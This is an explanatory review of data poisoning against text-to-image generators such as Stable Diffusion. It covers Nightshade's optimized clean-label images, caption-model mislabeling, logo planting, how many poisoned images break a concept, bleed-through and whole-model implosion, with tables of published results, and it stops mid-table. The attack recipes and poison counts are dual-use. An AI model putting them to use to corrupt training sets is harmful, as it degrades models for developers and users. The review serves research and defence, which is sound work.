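# Does poisoned training data compound across scrapes, and how fast do image generators degrade?

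## How scraped images become training data, and three meanings of compounding

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce pictures from written prompts. Developers train them on hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned images, most of them collected from the open web in automatic rounds called scrapes. Anyone who publishes pictures online may therefore contribute to a training set, and some people deliberately use this to poison the data. Data poisoning means altering an image, or attaching a misleading caption to it, so that a model trained on the pair learns something wrong.

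Much of the research on poisoned image generators concerns Nightshade, a tool from a group at the University of Chicago. Shan, Ding and colleagues proposed it in *Nightshade* (2023) as a way to deter scraping for artists and other image owners, who otherwise have only opt-out lists and do-not-crawl requests, which scrapers can ignore.

### From web page to training pair

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B, a public set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, from Common Crawl, a web archive that publishes a snapshot of around 3 billion pages roughly every month. They searched the page code for images with alt-text, the short description a browser shows when an image fails to load, and used that text as the caption. They then downloaded the images and discarded pairs with almost no text or very small files.

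The last filter removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space, where the cosine of the angle between two vectors indicates how well a picture and a sentence match. The team dropped English pairs with a cosine below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26.

The released dataset holds web addresses, captions and some metadata, but no images. A developer who uses it has to download the images again, and trains on whatever file is at each address that day. Duplicates are also common. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. Without deduplication, a poisoned image that many sites repost appears in the training data many times.

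Newer pipelines still draw on the web but process the data more heavily. Microsoft's Mage team, in *Mage-Flow* (2026), began with about 10 billion raw pairs from open datasets and kept 1.3 billion. They filtered for resolution, watermarks and visual quality, removed near-duplicates, and then used a vision-language model to replace the original captions, a step called recaptioning. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, also used model-written captions for their open set of 100 million training images. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) used billions of images, some of them from web crawls. When developers recaption images, a poisoner still controls the pixels but no longer writes the captions.

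### What training changes inside the model

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. A latent diffusion model works on compressed images rather than directly on pixels. A feature extractor (in practice a variational autoencoder, or VAE) compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pictures. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a 512 by 512 image with three color values per pixel becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers.

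The generator learns by removing noise. The training program takes the latent of a real image, adds random noise ε to produce a noisy version $z_t$ (where t sets the amount of noise), and has the network predict the noise, given the caption y:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here τ is the text encoder, which converts the caption into vectors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network whose weights change during training. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt.

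Words reach the image through cross-attention layers:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each region of the latent image has a query Q, and each piece of the caption has a key K and a value V. The match between a region's query and a word's key determines how much of that word's value goes into the region. The length of the vectors, d, only scales the numbers. After the model trains on enough captioned images of dogs, the word "dog" shifts the relevant regions toward latents that look like dogs.

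Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, point out that the feature extractor and the text encoder normally stay fixed while the generator trains. Poisoned pairs don't change either one, but they can corrupt the link between words and latents. Because the generator receives an image's latent and never the image itself, a dog photo with the latent of a cat affects training as a cat photo would.

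The newer *Mage-Flow* design keeps a frozen text encoder but has no separate cross-attention layers. Instead, text and image pieces attend to one another in a joint layer. Findings about cross-attention describe the older design, so applying them to the newer one requires further argument.

### Training from scratch and continued training

Training from scratch starts from random weights. According to Shan and colleagues, training the first Stable Diffusion this way took 150,000 GPU hours, or about $600,000. Continued training updates an existing model on further data and costs far less. The updated model inherits what the earlier one learned, including its errors.

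Shan and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 among the models that developers continuously trained from previous versions. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page, version 1.1 began from random weights and version 1.2 resumed from it. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* shows that 1.4 and 1.5 both resumed from 1.2, with 225,000 and 595,000 further training steps on the same subset of LAION images. Damage in 1.2 would therefore have passed to both, but damage that arose in 1.4 could not have reached 1.5.

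The whole family also trained on subsets of a single LAION collection. The family is a real case of continued training, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer adds a fresh scrape each time.

### Kinds of poison

A concept is a word for an object or style that can appear in a prompt, such as "dog" or "cubism". Dirty-label poison pairs an image with a plainly wrong caption, such as a photo of a cat with the text "a dog running in snow". On a web page, the wrong caption can go in the alt-text, which most visitors never see. But anyone who compares the image with the caption will notice the mismatch, and an automatic filter like LAION's may catch it too.

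Clean-label poison looks correct to people. Ding and colleagues give the example of a bird photo with the caption "bird" whose latent resembles that of a chandelier. Nightshade makes such images by optimization. To turn "dog" into "cat", its software picks captions that express "dog" strongly, finds the natural photo x that belongs to each, and has an open generator produce a typical cat picture $x^a$, the anchor. It then searches for a small change δ to the dog photo:

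$$\min_\delta\ D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\| < p$$

F is the feature extractor, D is a distance between features, and p is a cap on the visible change. The Nightshade team measured that change with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look to people, and capped it at 0.07. Making one poisoned image took 94 seconds on average on a single graphics card. The method needs a feature extractor to optimize against, and an attacker may not have the one inside the target model.

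A trigger is a fixed visual pattern, placed in poisoned images, that a model may learn to reproduce. Triggers come from research on backdoors, where a classifier behaves normally until the pattern appears in its input. Some backdoor attacks on diffusion models put the trigger in the text prompt instead, and Shan and colleagues note that those attacks assume access to the training procedure. Nightshade uses no trigger and targets ordinary prompts.

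Glaze and Mist also alter pixels to mislead a model, but they aim to disrupt style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a private copy of a generator on 10 to 20 images by one artist. Both assume that most or all of those images are protected. Nightshade targets the base model that all users share, where a few altered images compete with a very large number of clean ones. Glaze and Nightshade are easy to confuse because the same Chicago lab distributes both on its site, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. A successful Glaze experiment is evidence about small fine-tuning sets, but very weak evidence about scraped training data.

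### Measuring the damage

Attack success rate is the percentage of generated images that fail to show the requested concept. Shan and colleagues generate 1,000 images per concept from plain prompts such as "a photo of dog". A CLIP classifier assigns each image to one of 91 objects or 30 styles, and any image assigned to a different concept counts as a success for the attacker. They also had 185 people each rate 20 images on a five-point scale, with the two lowest ratings counting as success. Clean models score up to 8% on the classifier version, so small values are weak evidence of poisoning. The measure is also coarse, because a six-legged dog still counts as a dog and damage to untested concepts goes undetected.

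FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception-v3 turns every picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean m and covariance C of the features in the real set (R) and the generated set (G), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix:

$$\mathrm{FID} = |m_R - m_G|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,C_R + \mathrm{tr}\,C_G - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\sqrt{C_R C_G}$$

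A lower FID is better. The formula doesn't include prompts, which is a serious gap for poisoning research. A model that draws an excellent cat whenever someone asks for a dog could keep a good FID over a broad mix of prompts.

FID is also an unreliable measure of image quality. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) explains that features trained for recognition tend to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues lowered FID substantially without improving the images, by matching the mix of object classes in the real and generated sets. In the human study in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), CogView2 had the best FID, but raters ranked it third for fidelity and Stable Diffusion first.

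CLIP score is the cosine between the CLIP vectors of the image and its prompt, multiplied by 100, with negative values set to zero. Higher is better, and on this scale LAION's cutoff for English pairs would be 28. The score is largely insensitive to word order and negation, and it can be high for an image with the right objects in the wrong arrangement, as *When Cultures Meet* (2025) explains. It also tends to be higher for simple pictures than for detailed ones, according to *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025). In the 2023 human study, two generators scored higher than real photographs paired with their own captions, although raters judged the photographs the better match.

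Versions of CLIP filtered LAION-5B, encode the prompts in early Stable Diffusion models, label images for the attack success rate and produce the CLIP score. These checks are therefore less independent than they look, so it is useful to have human ratings as well.

### Poison count and poison share

Poison count is the number of poisoned images in a training set. Poison share is the fraction they make up, either of the whole set or of one concept's images. According to Shan and colleagues, earlier attacks on classifiers needed to poison roughly 5% to 20% of the whole set. Even 1% of a modern image dataset would be millions of images, which led many people to think generators were safe from poisoning.

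A fixed number of poisoned images is a much larger share of one concept's images than of the whole dataset. Shan and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B which they put at 600 million pairs, and found "dog" in about 0.1% of captions, or 600,000, and "alien" in 0.0087%, or around 52,000. So 1,000 poisoned images would equal 0.00017% of the dataset, 0.17% of the dog images and nearly 2% of the alien images. Counting a single word understates the clean data about a concept, though, because a model also learns about dogs from clean images of puppies and wolves. For "portrait", the share rises from 0.17% of pairs to 3.28% when related concepts are included.

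Continued training adds another denominator, because poisoned images can be compared with the clean images in the update or with those the model learned from earlier. In the Nightshade experiments, each update used 100,000 clean pairs. If "dog" is as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, the update holds about 100 clean dog images, and 1,000 poisoned ones would outnumber them ten to one. But the model being updated has already learned from an average of 986,000 clean samples per concept. A headline such as "100 images can poison a model" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the number of clean images too.

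### Three meanings of "compounding"

People who ask whether poison compounds may have any of three processes in mind, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

**Growth within one training set.** Damage compounds in this sense if each added poisoned image does more harm than the one before. Researchers test this by training copies of the same model on sets that differ only in their poison, then plotting damage against the amount of poison. They can add more poisoned images for one concept or poison more concepts. Either way, harm may spread to untargeted concepts that are close in meaning (bleed-through), and with many concepts poisoned at once the whole model may fail (implosion). The choice of measure can hide the shape of the curve. Attack success rate, for example, cannot pass 100%, so its curve has to flatten near the top even if the model keeps getting worse.

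**Build-up over successive updates.** Here a developer updates one model on scrape after scrape, and every scrape contains some poison. New poison adds damage while new clean images repair it. As a simplification, suppose that a fraction r of the existing damage survives each update and that each scrape adds a fixed amount a:

$$d_{n+1} = r\,d_n + a$$

Suppose each scrape adds damage a, and a fraction r of the existing damage survives each round. If r is 1, damage grows in a straight line. If r is below 1, it levels off at a/(1−r), so when half survives each round, the total never exceeds twice the harm of a single scrape. Real models need not follow this equation, but it shows that the repair rate matters as much as the supply of poison. Retraining from scratch sets the inherited damage to zero, but old poison can still return if the developer keeps earlier scrapes and adds to them. The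 number of poisoned images then rises with every scrape, but their share rises only if the new scrape has a higher share of poison than the existing collection.

**Feedback through published images.** Users post a poisoned model's images, a later scrape collects them, and the next model trains on them, so the amount of poison in one round depends on the damage in the round before. A swapped concept spreads this way only if someone publishes, for example, a picture of a cat still captioned "dog", and a user who wanted a dog has good reason to delete it instead. Subtler flaws might spread more easily because nobody notices them. Ding and colleagues distinguish this kind of loop from poisoning itself. A poisoning attack takes effect within a single training cycle, whereas model collapse, the decline of models trained on earlier models' outputs, needs no attacker and appeared only after many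 cycles in the work they cite.

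## Experiments that poison one concept

The Nightshade study has the fullest measurements of damage to a single concept. The Chicago group released it in October 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The models it tested are now old, the newest being Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which came out in mid-2023. Later studies are smaller and are easiest to understand in comparison with this one.

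Shan and colleagues trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public set of web images with cleaned-up alt-text. They also continued training three pretrained generators (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) on new data that contained poison. The paper lists 100,000 clean images per update in the main text but 50,000 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, poison made up nearly twice as large a share of each update as the main text implies.

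The team tried to poison the model into generating another concept in place of each of the 121 objects and art styles, and scored the outputs with the CLIP classifier and human raters.

### How damage rises with the number of poisoned images

The simpler attack used dirty-label poison, such as ordinary cat photos with captions about dogs. For the model trained from scratch, human raters judged 82% of the outputs to be failures when the training set included 500 of these images, and 98% when it included 1,000. Those amounts are 0.05% and 0.1% of the training set, far less than earlier attacks on classifiers needed.

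The optimized Nightshade images did similar damage with about a tenth as many images as the dirty-label attack. Fifty gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The comparison is rough because people judged the dirty-label results, while a classifier judged the Nightshade results.

The classifier also misses some of the harm. Shan and colleagues asked their raters about the images that still passed as the right concept. The raters found only 40% of these images usable when the training data included 25 poisoned images, and only 20% when it included 50. Since the classifier accepts 20% to 30% of the outputs at 50 poisoned images, someone who asks that model for a dog gets a usable dog roughly one time in twenty.

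In 2025 the same lab published a finer curve for a different kind of poison in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues). Recaptioning overwrites false captions, so they attacked the captioning model instead. For example, they made small pixel changes to a photo of a statue so that the captioning model described it as a cat. The generator then trains on the photo with the false caption.

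They updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 several times with different amounts of this poison. The table gives the attack success rate according to the CLIP classifier.

| Poisoned images per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

The first 25 poisoned images raise the share of incorrect images by 49 percentage points, the next 25 by 24, and the remaining 75 by only 13. Damage in this experiment therefore doesn't compound in the sense that each poisoned image does more harm than the one before. Part of the flattening comes from the 100% ceiling. The share of correct images falls from 91% to 42% and then to 18%, so each of the first two batches of 25 eliminates more than half of the remaining correct images. After that the decline is uneven, which may be noise, because each point on the curve averages only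 10 generated images for each of 25 concepts.

This curve also doesn't isolate the effect of poisoning a single concept, because Wu and colleagues poisoned all 25 concepts in the same update of 12,500 pairs. At the highest dose, a quarter of the update was poison, which is an extreme share, and damage from one concept may have spread to others.

Still, the two Chicago studies can be compared at a few points:

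| Experiment | Training data | Poisoned images per concept | Share of training data, per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, dirty-label, from scratch | 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 98% (people) |
| Wu and colleagues, mislabeled, from scratch | about 500,000 pairs | 500 | 0.1% | 97% (classifier) |
| Shan and colleagues, optimized, updates | 100,000 pairs | 50 | 0.05% | 70–80% (classifier) |
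| Wu and colleagues, mislabeled, update | 12,500 pairs | 50 | 0.4% | 82% (classifier) |

The two models trained from scratch reached nearly the same success rate at the same share of poison. In the updates, 50 poisoned images did about the same damage in both studies, although their share was eight times higher in one. So the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share when a developer updates an existing model. But the studies used different poison, concepts and training settings, so this is only a hint.

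### Why optimized images need smaller numbers

At each training step, the program changes the model's weights in the direction that would have reduced its error on the current images. A poisoned image therefore has a lasting influence if it changes the weights strongly and the other poisoned images change them in the same direction. Ordinary mislabeled photos do not meet these conditions well. One photo of a cat labeled as a dog may show a black kitten on a sofa and another a tabby in long grass, so the model learns something about sofas or grass as well as that dogs look like cats. These extra changes point in different directions and partly cancel out. Captions also vary, and many mention a dog only in passing.

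Nightshade reduces the variation in both captions and images. It uses only captions with a strong link to "dog", and its anchor pictures look much alike because a generator made them from a short, plain prompt. Every poisoned photo then pushes "dog" toward the same small region of latent space. The pixel optimization mainly hides the poisoning from people.

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to this uniformity when they tried Nightshade's method for their own goal of planting logos in generated images. They optimized varied dog photos toward one fixed picture of a cat. The resulting model drew that same cat almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, so a request for a dog playing in a pool produced the cat without a pool. When they used many different cat pictures as targets, the attack either failed, with the model still drawing dogs, or made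 the images much worse.

Their version is more extreme than the original, because Shan and colleagues used a set of generated cat pictures rather than a single one. But it supports Shan and colleagues' explanation, since the effect weakened once the targets varied. It also helps to interpret another Nightshade result. With longer prompts, such as ones that put the object in a rainforest or asked for a view from behind, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. An image of a cat counts as a success with or without the rainforest, so that figure doesn't measure how much of the rest of the prompt the model followed.

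Wu and colleagues suggest another reason why changing pixels might make poison more potent. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, their altered images had a 95% success rate, against 85% for plain dirty-label images with the same kind of wrong caption. The generator's error was also higher on the altered images, and Wu and colleagues think this led to larger weight changes at each step. But on SDXL the two kinds of poison were about equal (94% and 93%), and on FLUX, a 2024 generator built on a transformer, dirty-label images reached 100% and altered ones 99%. Success rates at these doses are so high that one attack has little room to beat another.

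### Concept sparsity and the 2% relation

A few hundred poisoned images can matter in a huge dataset because most concepts have few images, a property Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, more than 92% of the concepts they checked each appear in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images.

The number of poisoned images an attack needs grows in proportion to the number of clean ones. Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and counted an attack as successful if it scored above 90% on the classifier. On average, success took poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept.

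For example, 0.104% of LAION-Aesthetic relates to the concept "dragon", counting images about closely related words. An update of 100,000 images with the same mix would hold about 104 such images, so adding 100 poisoned ones would make nearly half of the update's dragon-related data poisoned. With the appendix's figure of 50,000 images, the poisoned share would be about two thirds.

If a model were trained from scratch on all 600 million images, about 624,000 of them would relate to dragons, and 2% of that is about 12,500 poisoned images. For "portrait", which covers 3.28% of the dataset by meaning, the same arithmetic gives about 390,000. Both numbers extrapolate far beyond what the team tested, because its largest from-scratch run used 1 million images. The relationship may well stop being linear somewhere in between.

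The 2% relation also doesn't transfer directly to updates. Two percent of the 104 dragon images in the update would be two poisoned images, and no experiment has shown that two are enough. Two percent of the 624,000 dragon images in the model's original training would be about 12,500, yet around 100 poisoned images were enough in the tests. This is probably because an update trains only on the new images. The model keeps some of what it learned about dragons, but only about a hundred clean images in the update reinforce it. So the relation is best treated as a rule for training from scratch, and the low counts in the update experiments depend on the updates being small.

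A company that adds hundreds of millions of new images at a time would presumably dilute the poison much more, but none of these experiments tested an update of that size.

### Bleed-through to related concepts

Poison aimed at "dog" also damages "puppy" and "wolf", because the text encoder gives related words similar vectors. To measure this spread, Shan and colleagues sorted 2,000 concepts into bands by the straight-line distance between their text vectors and that of the poisoned concept, then recorded the attack's average success rate in each band.

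| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the band (average) | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning a concept affects its closest neighbors almost as much as the concept itself. The effect drops quickly with distance, and beyond a distance of 9 the rate is within the range of clean models.

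This table is also the study's best evidence of what happens after the target concept is already ruined. Between 200 and 300 poisoned images, the target's success rate changes by only one point, but the rate for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 rises from 36% to 55%. If we multiply each band's rate by its number of concepts and add up everything within a distance of 9, the total damage is equivalent to about 25 completely broken concepts at 100 poisoned images, 35 at 200 and 46 at 300. These sums include a few points of ordinary classifier error, but they suggest that total damage keeps growing at a steady rate after the target has hit its ceiling.

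Bleed-through also makes it hard to avoid the damage by rewording a prompt. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model failed on prompts for a dragon, a castle in *The Lord of the Rings* and a painting by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, none of which contain the phrase.

Poisoning one concept also harms related concepts, which widens the attack's effect. But the same connections let clean pictures of puppies and wolves protect "dog". A concept with many close relatives therefore needs more poison to break, and breaking it harms more concepts.

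### Transfer between generators

Artists can't know which generator will train on their poisoned images, so Shan and colleagues made poison with each of their four models and used it against the others. With 200 poisoned images, the success rate was lower than against the model used to make the poison, but it stayed above 72%. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, and they suspect that SDXL's better performance gives it features that generalize more.

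Two years later, the same lab was less optimistic about transfer. Wu and colleagues write that clean-label poison computed for one model is likely to have little effect on others, and they use this to argue for attacking the captioning model instead. They don't report a new transfer test for Nightshade to support this. The lab's earlier and later claims could both be true if the 2023 generators resembled each other more than today's do, but the evidence for transfer covers only that older group.

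Mislabeled images avoid the problem, since a statue with a caption about a cat is wrong for any generator. That is probably why Wu and colleagues' poison worked about equally well on SDXL and FLUX, whose internal designs differ a lot. The poison does have to fool the captioning model, and their standard attack worked less than 1% of the time on captioning models they hadn't optimized it against. They needed a stronger version, optimized against eight image encoders at once, to do better.

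### Checks by other groups

There is little independent evidence. The closest thing to a replication comes from work on defense. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted to show that giving a feature extractor extra training to resist pixel changes would protect a generator. To test this against an attack, they updated a pretrained generator on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic, mixing in various shares of Nightshade images.

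With the standard feature extractor, the attack worked easily even at low shares of poisoned images. In one example, the poisoned model drew a car when asked for a cake. With the hardened extractor, the attack mostly failed, including in a test with 100 poisoned images and visible pixel changes.

This is good evidence that the basic effect is real and that people outside Chicago can reproduce it, but weaker evidence about its size. Lee and colleagues plot their success rates without listing the values, and their update was a tenth of the size given in the Nightshade paper's main text. They also counted a success whenever the CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell below 0.25, so a bad picture of a cake could count even if it looked nothing like a car. The result from the hardened extractor also fits the mechanism well, because if the pixel changes no longer move the latent, the generator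 just receives the latent of a cake.

Jang and colleagues' result points somewhat the other way, because their version of Nightshade lost its effect when the target images varied. Sangwon Jang and Sung Ju Hwang worked on both papers, so the two are not entirely separate checks.

In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that poisoning can make a generator produce unsafe images from harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". This is a different attack, but it supports the general claim that poison can change what individual prompts produce. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined Nightshade images without training generators on them. They found that altered images still group together by what they show, with a smaller pattern on top that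 comes from the protection tool. They studied the features of a system that detects such images, so their results don't show how a generator would respond.

*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on LoRA plugins, small add-on files that adapt a generator to a style or character and that people share on sites such as Civitai. Chen and colleagues discuss Nightshade as earlier work. They consider it impractical to assume that an attacker can manipulate massive public datasets, and their own attack plants the damage directly in the plugin. Their objection is reasonable for a lone attacker who wants quick results, but it applies less to Nightshade's intended use, in which many artists each poison their own pictures and scrapers collect them.

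No outside group appears to have repeated the full Nightshade experiment, with a model trained from scratch and a wide range of concepts. Nobody seems to have published a dose-response curve for a single concept on any generator released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model with a relevant result is FLUX, from August 2024, for which Wu and colleagues report only one dose. Current generators train on recaptioned images, and many use different feature extractors from the 2023 models, so the earlier counts of 50 or 200 images could be too low or too high for them.

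### Poison that leaves quality intact

Nightshade breaks the link between a word and its picture, and users notice quickly. Poison can also leave that link intact and add something to the picture, as Jang and colleagues did with logos. They first taught a generator to draw a logo, then had it find a place in an existing image where the logo would look natural and repaint only that area. They kept the original captions and fine-tuned SDXL on the edited images. One of their two test cases used a set of 3,000 Midjourney images.

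Jang and colleagues call their attack trigger-free because the logo appears without any special word in the prompt, though this report counts the logo itself as a trigger. In a second version, they placed the logo only on backpacks, which tied it to one word and made this a single-concept attack. They report the share of generated images in which detection software found the logo.

| Share of the fine-tuning set with the logo | Logo on all kinds of images | Logo only on backpacks |
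|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested |

Concept sparsity matters here too. When the logo is not tied to a particular word, it appears in less than half of the outputs, even if every training image carries it. When the logo is confined to backpacks, poisoning 5% of the set produces it slightly more often than that. The backpack curve is nearly straight up to 5% and then flattens, much like the curves for swapped concepts.

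The true rates are probably a little lower than those in the table, because people agreed with the detection software on about 85% of the images it had flagged.

Unlike Nightshade, this attack changed little else. The average CLIP score on the Midjourney prompts went from 31.4 to 31.3, and a measure of style similarity on the other test set, a tarot deck, went from 0.880 to 0.872. Nightshade's measure of attack success would not detect the damage, because an image of a backpack with an unwanted logo still shows a backpack. People also had trouble spotting the poisoned training images, and rejected far fewer of them than of images with a logo simply pasted on.

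The shares of poisoned images are much higher than in the Nightshade experiments, though. Fine-tuning on 3,000 images for 20 passes gives each poisoned image far more weight than it would have in a scrape of billions, and almost no one could poison 5% of such a scrape. The attack suits someone who publishes a ready-made dataset for others to download, which is the scenario Jang and colleagues had in mind. The same method also made Stable Diffusion 1.5 (27.6% of images) and FLUX (23.9%) produce logos. It works on both because the logo is part of the picture itself and doesn't depend on any particular feature extractor.

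## Experiments that poison many concepts at once

If many artists use poisoning tools without coordinating, a scrape may contain poison aimed at hundreds of different words. Shan and colleagues first tested whether separate attacks interfere with each other by poisoning "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce impressionism in the same model, with 100 images each. A prompt that mentioned both gave a cat in an impressionist style, so both attacks worked at once. When they poisoned hundreds of concepts, the model also failed on words that nobody had attacked. Ding and colleagues, from the same Chicago lab, later named this failure implosion.

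### Quality scores for the whole model

Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training captions and added 100 Nightshade images for each. They then generated 20,000 pictures from the captions of MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and computed FID and CLIP score. They did this for an update of SDXL and for the model they had trained from scratch on 1 million pairs.

The poison shares in the table are calculated from the counts. The SDXL shares are based on an assumed 100,000 clean images in the update, as in the paper's main text.

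| Poisoned concepts | SDXL update: poison share | FID | CLIP score | From scratch: poison share | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.0 | 33 | 0% | 17.2 | 31 |
| 100 | 9% | 28.5 | 27 | 1.0% | 22.5 | 29 |
| 250 | 20% | 39.6 | 24 | 2.4% | 29.3 | 27 |
| 500 | 33% | 47.4 | 21 | 4.8% | 36.1 | 24 |
| 1,000 | not tested | – | – | 9.1% | 44.2 | 22 |

A model that outputs random noise has an FID of 49.4 and a CLIP score of 20, according to Shan and colleagues. SDXL came close to both scores with 500 poisoned concepts. With 250, it was already worse than AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 that scored 35.5 and 26. The team also looked at SDXL's pictures for three prompts that no attack had targeted: "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". These were noticeably worse at 250 poisoned concepts and looked like random noise at 500 to 1,000.

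The noise value of 49.4 is strange, because pure static usually gets an FID in the hundreds against real photographs. It is safer to treat it as a reference point within this paper than as a real upper limit. The CLIP scores don't depend on the noise value, and they fall in the same pattern.

The scores, such as the FID of 39.6, also don't separate damage on prompts that contain poisoned words from damage on other prompts. MS-COCO captions mention many everyday objects, so some of the test prompts probably contained poisoned words.

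### Share of usable images

Ding and colleagues separated the two. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 images and poisoned 100, 250 or 500 common nouns, with 40 poisoned images for each. They kept the total at 50,000, so the poisoned images replaced clean ones rather than adding to them. At 500 concepts, 20,000 of the images were poisoned and 30,000 were clean. They tested both dirty-label poison and clean-label poison made with the released Nightshade code.

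Ding and colleagues then prompted each model with "a photo of" each of 1,000 common nouns, generating five images per noun. Half of the nouns came from the pool that supplied the poisoned concepts, and the other half were never poisoned. An image counted as usable if its CLIP score exceeded 23.6, a cutoff that 90% of a clean model's images pass, and it scored above 6.5 on a CLIP-based measure of visual appeal. The researchers did not use FID because they consider it a poor measure of visual quality.

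The table gives the percentage of usable images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two other base models updated in the same way.

| Poisoned concepts | Poison share of the update | SD 1.5, dirty-label | SD 1.5, clean-label | SD 2.1, dirty-label | SDXL, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 89.1% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 8% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 18.1% | 49.5% |
| 250 | 20% | 41.6% | 55.2% | 17.0% | 45.6% |
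| 500 | 40% | 35.6% | 47.3% | 11.6% | 38.4% |

Poisoning many concepts degraded images for untargeted words about as much as for targeted ones. In the dirty-label runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 poisoned concepts, 65.6% of the images for untargeted nouns matched their prompt, against 63.8% for targeted nouns. With 500 poisoned concepts, the untargeted nouns did slightly worse (34.0% against 37.4%). Bleed-through from synonyms may explain part of this, but only about a fifth of the never-poisoned nouns have a synonym among the words that the team could poison.

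In the clean-label run with 100 concepts, images matched the prompt more often for the targeted nouns (81.0%) than for the others (71.7%). Forty Nightshade images per concept were apparently too few to make the model replace most of the concepts with others, but together they made the whole model worse. Someone who tested only the targeted nouns would have concluded that the attack had mostly failed.

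Clean-label poison did less damage than dirty-label poison at every step. The photos in dirty-label poison contradict their captions, while a clean-label photo, such as a slightly altered picture of a bird captioned "bird", still largely matches its caption. Ding and colleagues call their measure of this mismatch alignment difficulty.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 broke in a different way. With 100 poisoned concepts, 85.4% of its images still passed the CLIP test, but only 28.8% passed the test for appeal. Many were blocks of a single color. Ding and colleagues suspect the decoder, the part that turns latents back into pictures. The model's makers had tuned it on high-quality images, and it may produce nothing sensible from the unusual latents of a damaged generator. The team did not swap the decoder to check. If they are right, the same poison can cause very different amounts of visible damage depending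 on parts of the model that it never changes.

The team also trained models from scratch on 150,000 images. The share of usable images was 72.8% without poison and 52.2%, 46.8% and 47.8% with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned concepts. The paper's text gives 40 poisoned images per concept for these runs, but the formula in its setup gives 120. Poison would make up 2.7%, 6.7% and 13.3% of the training images at the first dose, and 8%, 20% and 40% at the second. The second is more likely, because the paper also describes the poison ratio as the same as in the updates, and the measured mismatch between images and captions is nearly identical.

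### Loss per percentage point of poison

These experiments can show whether damage speeds up as more concepts are poisoned. One way to check is to divide the loss at each step by the percentage points of poison added in that step.

| Experiment | First step | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in FID, SDXL update | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | – |
| Rise in FID, from scratch | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
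| Usable images lost (points), SD 1.5 dirty-label | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Usable images lost (points), SD 1.5 clean-label | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | – |
| Usable images lost (points), SDXL dirty-label | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |
| Usable images lost (points), SD 2.1 dirty-label | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |

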